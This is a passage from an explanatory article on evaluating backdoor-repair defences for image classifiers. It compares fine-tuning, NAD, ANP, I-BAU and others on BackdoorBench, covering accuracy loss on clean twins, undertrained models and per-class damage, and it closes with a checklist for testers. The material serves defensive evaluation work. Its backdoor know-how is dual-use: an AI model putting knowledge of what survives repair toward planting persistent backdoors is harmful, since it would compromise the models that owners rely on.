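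| Fine-pruning | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Fine-tuning and NAD barely harm a model that has no backdoor. I-BAU does much more damage, and ABL destroyed 41 of 50 backdoor-free twins across all the attacks tested. ABL always unlearns the images with the lowest loss, and in a dataset with almost no poison those images are clean. Neural Cleanse repairs a model only when it detects a backdoor, but it raised a false alarm on five of the eleven BadNets twins. Each of those unnecessary repairs lost the model an average of 2.71 points.

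ANP's figure is too favourable because BackdoorBench chooses how much to prune by measuring ASR on the test set, which a real defender can't do. Choosing the amount by clean accuracy alone raises ANP's accuracy loss on the twin from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

SAU lowers the twin's accuracy more than the backdoored model's because the twin starts higher. Before SAU, the twin's accuracy was 93.7%, while poisoning had already lowered the backdoored model's to 91.7%. After SAU, the twin is at about 91.0% and the backdoored model at about 90.3%, so the twin is still slightly more accurate.

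This difference also means a tester can't simply subtract the twin's loss and attribute the remainder to removing the backdoor. Some defences repair part of the damage that poisoning did to clean accuracy, and it isn't clear how much of their effect to count as removal. *TARE* therefore recommends reporting the two losses side by side.

The twin's loss is useful to an owner who only suspects a backdoor. If the model has one with probability $p$, the expected loss of accuracy is

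$$(1-p)\times\text{loss on the twin} + p\times\text{loss on the backdoored model}$$

In the BadNets tests, fine-tuning has a lower expected loss than fine-pruning when $p$ is below about 43%, and a higher one above that. Both methods removed this backdoor from every model, so expected loss is a fair way to choose between them here. On Blend and WaNet, *TARE* found no pair of defences whose order clearly reversed as $p$ changed.

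The amount of clean data also affects how much accuracy a model loses. When fine-pruning removed 30% of the channels from models without a backdoor, their accuracy fell by 3.79 points if the clean set was 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points if it was all of the training data. Accuracy losses from papers that used different amounts of clean data aren't comparable.

A tester without an exact twin can use another clean model with the same architecture and training settings. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, this estimated the repaired twin's accuracy with an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points, which is too imprecise for the tester to detect an accuracy loss as small as fine-tuning's 0.13 points. For I-BAU, ANP and the other less stable methods, the typical error was 1.6 to 6.8 points, so the tester would need to average over several models.

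### Why some repairs seem to improve accuracy

In BackdoorBench's public results, several defences appear to raise clean accuracy, especially against WaNet. *TARE* traced these gains mainly to the learning-rate schedule used to train the backdoored models.

Training usually starts with a high learning rate and ends with a low one, which lets the model settle. BackdoorBench trains most of its models for 100 epochs while gradually lowering the rate. For three of its sixteen attacks (WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP), the first drop comes at epoch 100, when training is already over. The original attacks used 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the training without moving the drops earlier. These models are undertrained, so the extra training in a repair improves them whether or not they have a backdoor.

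The WaNet twins show the effect clearly. Their accuracy was 91.50% with the faulty schedule and 94.18% with the usual one. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD brought them to nearly the same average accuracy in both cases, so the apparent cost depends on the starting point:

$$\text{faulty schedule:}\quad 91.50 - 93.34 = -1.84$$

$$\text{usual schedule:}\quad 94.18 - 93.40 = +0.78$$

The same repairs seem to improve the model by 1.84 points in the first case and worsen it by 0.78 points in the second. In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained the BadNets twins with the faulty schedule, and an average drop of 0.50 points became a gain of 2.08.

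BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating, which combines the drop in ASR with the loss of clean accuracy, can hide the problem. Suppose a repair lowers ASR from 98% to 2% and leaves accuracy at 93%. If the model started at 94%, the rating is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.96 - 0.01 + 1) = 0.975$$

If an undertrained model started at 90% accuracy, the repair would seem to gain three points. The rating counts this as no loss and comes to 0.98, so of two equally good repaired models, the one that started out worse scores higher. *TARE* calculated the accuracy changes behind the public results for five defences. The rating would have hidden a gain in 13 of the 15 cases with the faulty training schedule and in none of the 25 cases with properly trained models.

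Rankings of defences against a single attack are fairly reliable, because every defence starts from the same model. Correcting the schedule for WaNet changed the order of only three of 28 pairs of defences, and none of those three differences was clear across repeated runs. Comparisons between attacks, and claims that a method improves accuracy, are less reliable. Of 48 defence papers that the researchers read in full, two relied on these models to claim that their defence did not reduce accuracy. One of them, CGD, reported a gain of 3.4 points on WaNet. In the *TARE* tests, CGD raised the accuracy of a WaNet twin by 2.43 points under the faulty schedule but lowered it by 0.41 points under the usual one.

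### The same attack trained in two ways

Training also affects whether a repair removes the backdoor. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed BadNets in all 33 attempts in BackdoorBench with the usual training schedule, but in only 15 of 33 with the faulty one.

This may help explain why NAD left an ASR of 1.4% in BackdoorBench but 48% in the *TARE* researchers' own code, although both used the same trigger, target class and repair settings. The two setups differed mainly in how they trained the backdoored model. BackdoorBench used 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, while the researchers used 40 epochs at 0.1. The poisoning rates and ResNet-18 versions also differed.

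To find the cause, they changed the training settings in their own code and repaired three new models for each version:

| Set-up | Training of the backdoored model | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | 100 epochs, rate 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Own code | 40 epochs, rate 0.1 | 36.9% | 48% |
| Own code | 40 epochs, rate 0.01 | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| Own code | 100 epochs, rate 0.01 | 2.0% | 2.4% |

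Changing both the learning rate and the number of epochs removed almost all of the gap, so the differences in network and poisoning rate are probably not the main cause. Lowering the learning rate alone helped fine-tuning but hardly changed the result for NAD. The longer training also left a slightly weaker backdoor, with an ASR of 90% before repair instead of about 95%. Three models are too few to tell whether the longer training itself or the weaker backdoor reduced the gap.

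The defender's own settings can make as much difference. In the researchers' code, ten epochs of fine-tuning left an average ASR of 85.6% at a learning rate of 0.01, 61.3% at 0.02 and 1.8% at 0.05. The highest rate also lowered clean accuracy by more than four points. A result such as "NAD leaves 1.4%" therefore describes one combination of attack training and repair settings, and a defender who downloads a model usually knows only the repair settings.

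### Look for damage to individual classes

Even a correctly measured change in overall accuracy can hide serious damage to one class. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured the accuracy $A_c$ of each class $c$ before and after repair and defined its loss as

$$D_c = \max\big(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big)$$

The reported measures are the largest accuracy loss in any one class and the average loss over the worst-affected fifth of the classes. Overall accuracy can obscure these losses. On CIFAR-100, a 50-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only half a point, and gains in other classes can cancel even that.

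The September 2026 study covers six repair methods and three single-target attacks, with a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. For each repair, the researchers chose the most accurate version with an ASR of 10% or less. This table gives the change in overall accuracy for BadNets, followed by the loss in the worst class, both in points:

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
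| Fine-tuning | −0.56 / 2.60 | −0.58 / 13.67 | +0.47 / 7.52 |
| NAD | −6.71 / 18.00 | −8.98 / 30.33 | +0.28 / 10.19 |
| ANP | −1.20 / 15.53 | −1.91 / 52.00 | −0.33 / 7.12 |
| I-BAU | −2.28 / 9.23 | −4.60 / 29.00 | −1.01 / 29.44 |

The 52-point loss was on the attacker's target class. A repair that makes the model less likely to predict the target can also stop it recognising real images of that class. But checking only the target would miss most of the damage, because in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target was not the worst-affected class in any run. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes, so a defender can't know in advance which classes to check.

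Some of these losses are probably chance. With 100 test images per class on CIFAR-100, accuracy on one class can easily shift by several points, and the largest drop among 100 classes will be bigger. But chance can't plausibly explain a loss of 52 points. It also can't plausibly explain the case in which D3, a method that pushes the weights away from their starting point, raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points but lowered accuracy on one class by 24 to 26 points in every run. Running the same repair on a twin would help show how much of the damage the procedure itself causes.

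The study doesn't include multi-target attacks. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, so the kind of damage ANP caused could affect any class. An owner can check for this damage without knowing the trigger, using only labeled, held-out clean images.

### A short checklist

1. Confirm that each test backdoor works before the repair, and train several models for each attack.
2. Choose the repair settings using only information a real defender would have, and record the amount of clean data.
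3. Report ASR and robust accuracy for every trigger, broken down by true class, with the worst run beside the average.
4. Compare each ASR with that of a clean model on the same triggered images.
5. Test whether the backdoor returns, and run the same test on a model that never had one. Repeat it after any later training on data from outside.
6. Run the repair on a clean twin, and print its loss of accuracy beside the backdoored model's, with any gains left as negative numbers.
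7. If a repair improves accuracy, check whether the original model was undertrained.
8. Report the loss for every class, and set a limit in advance for classes where mistakes are dangerous, such as stop signs.
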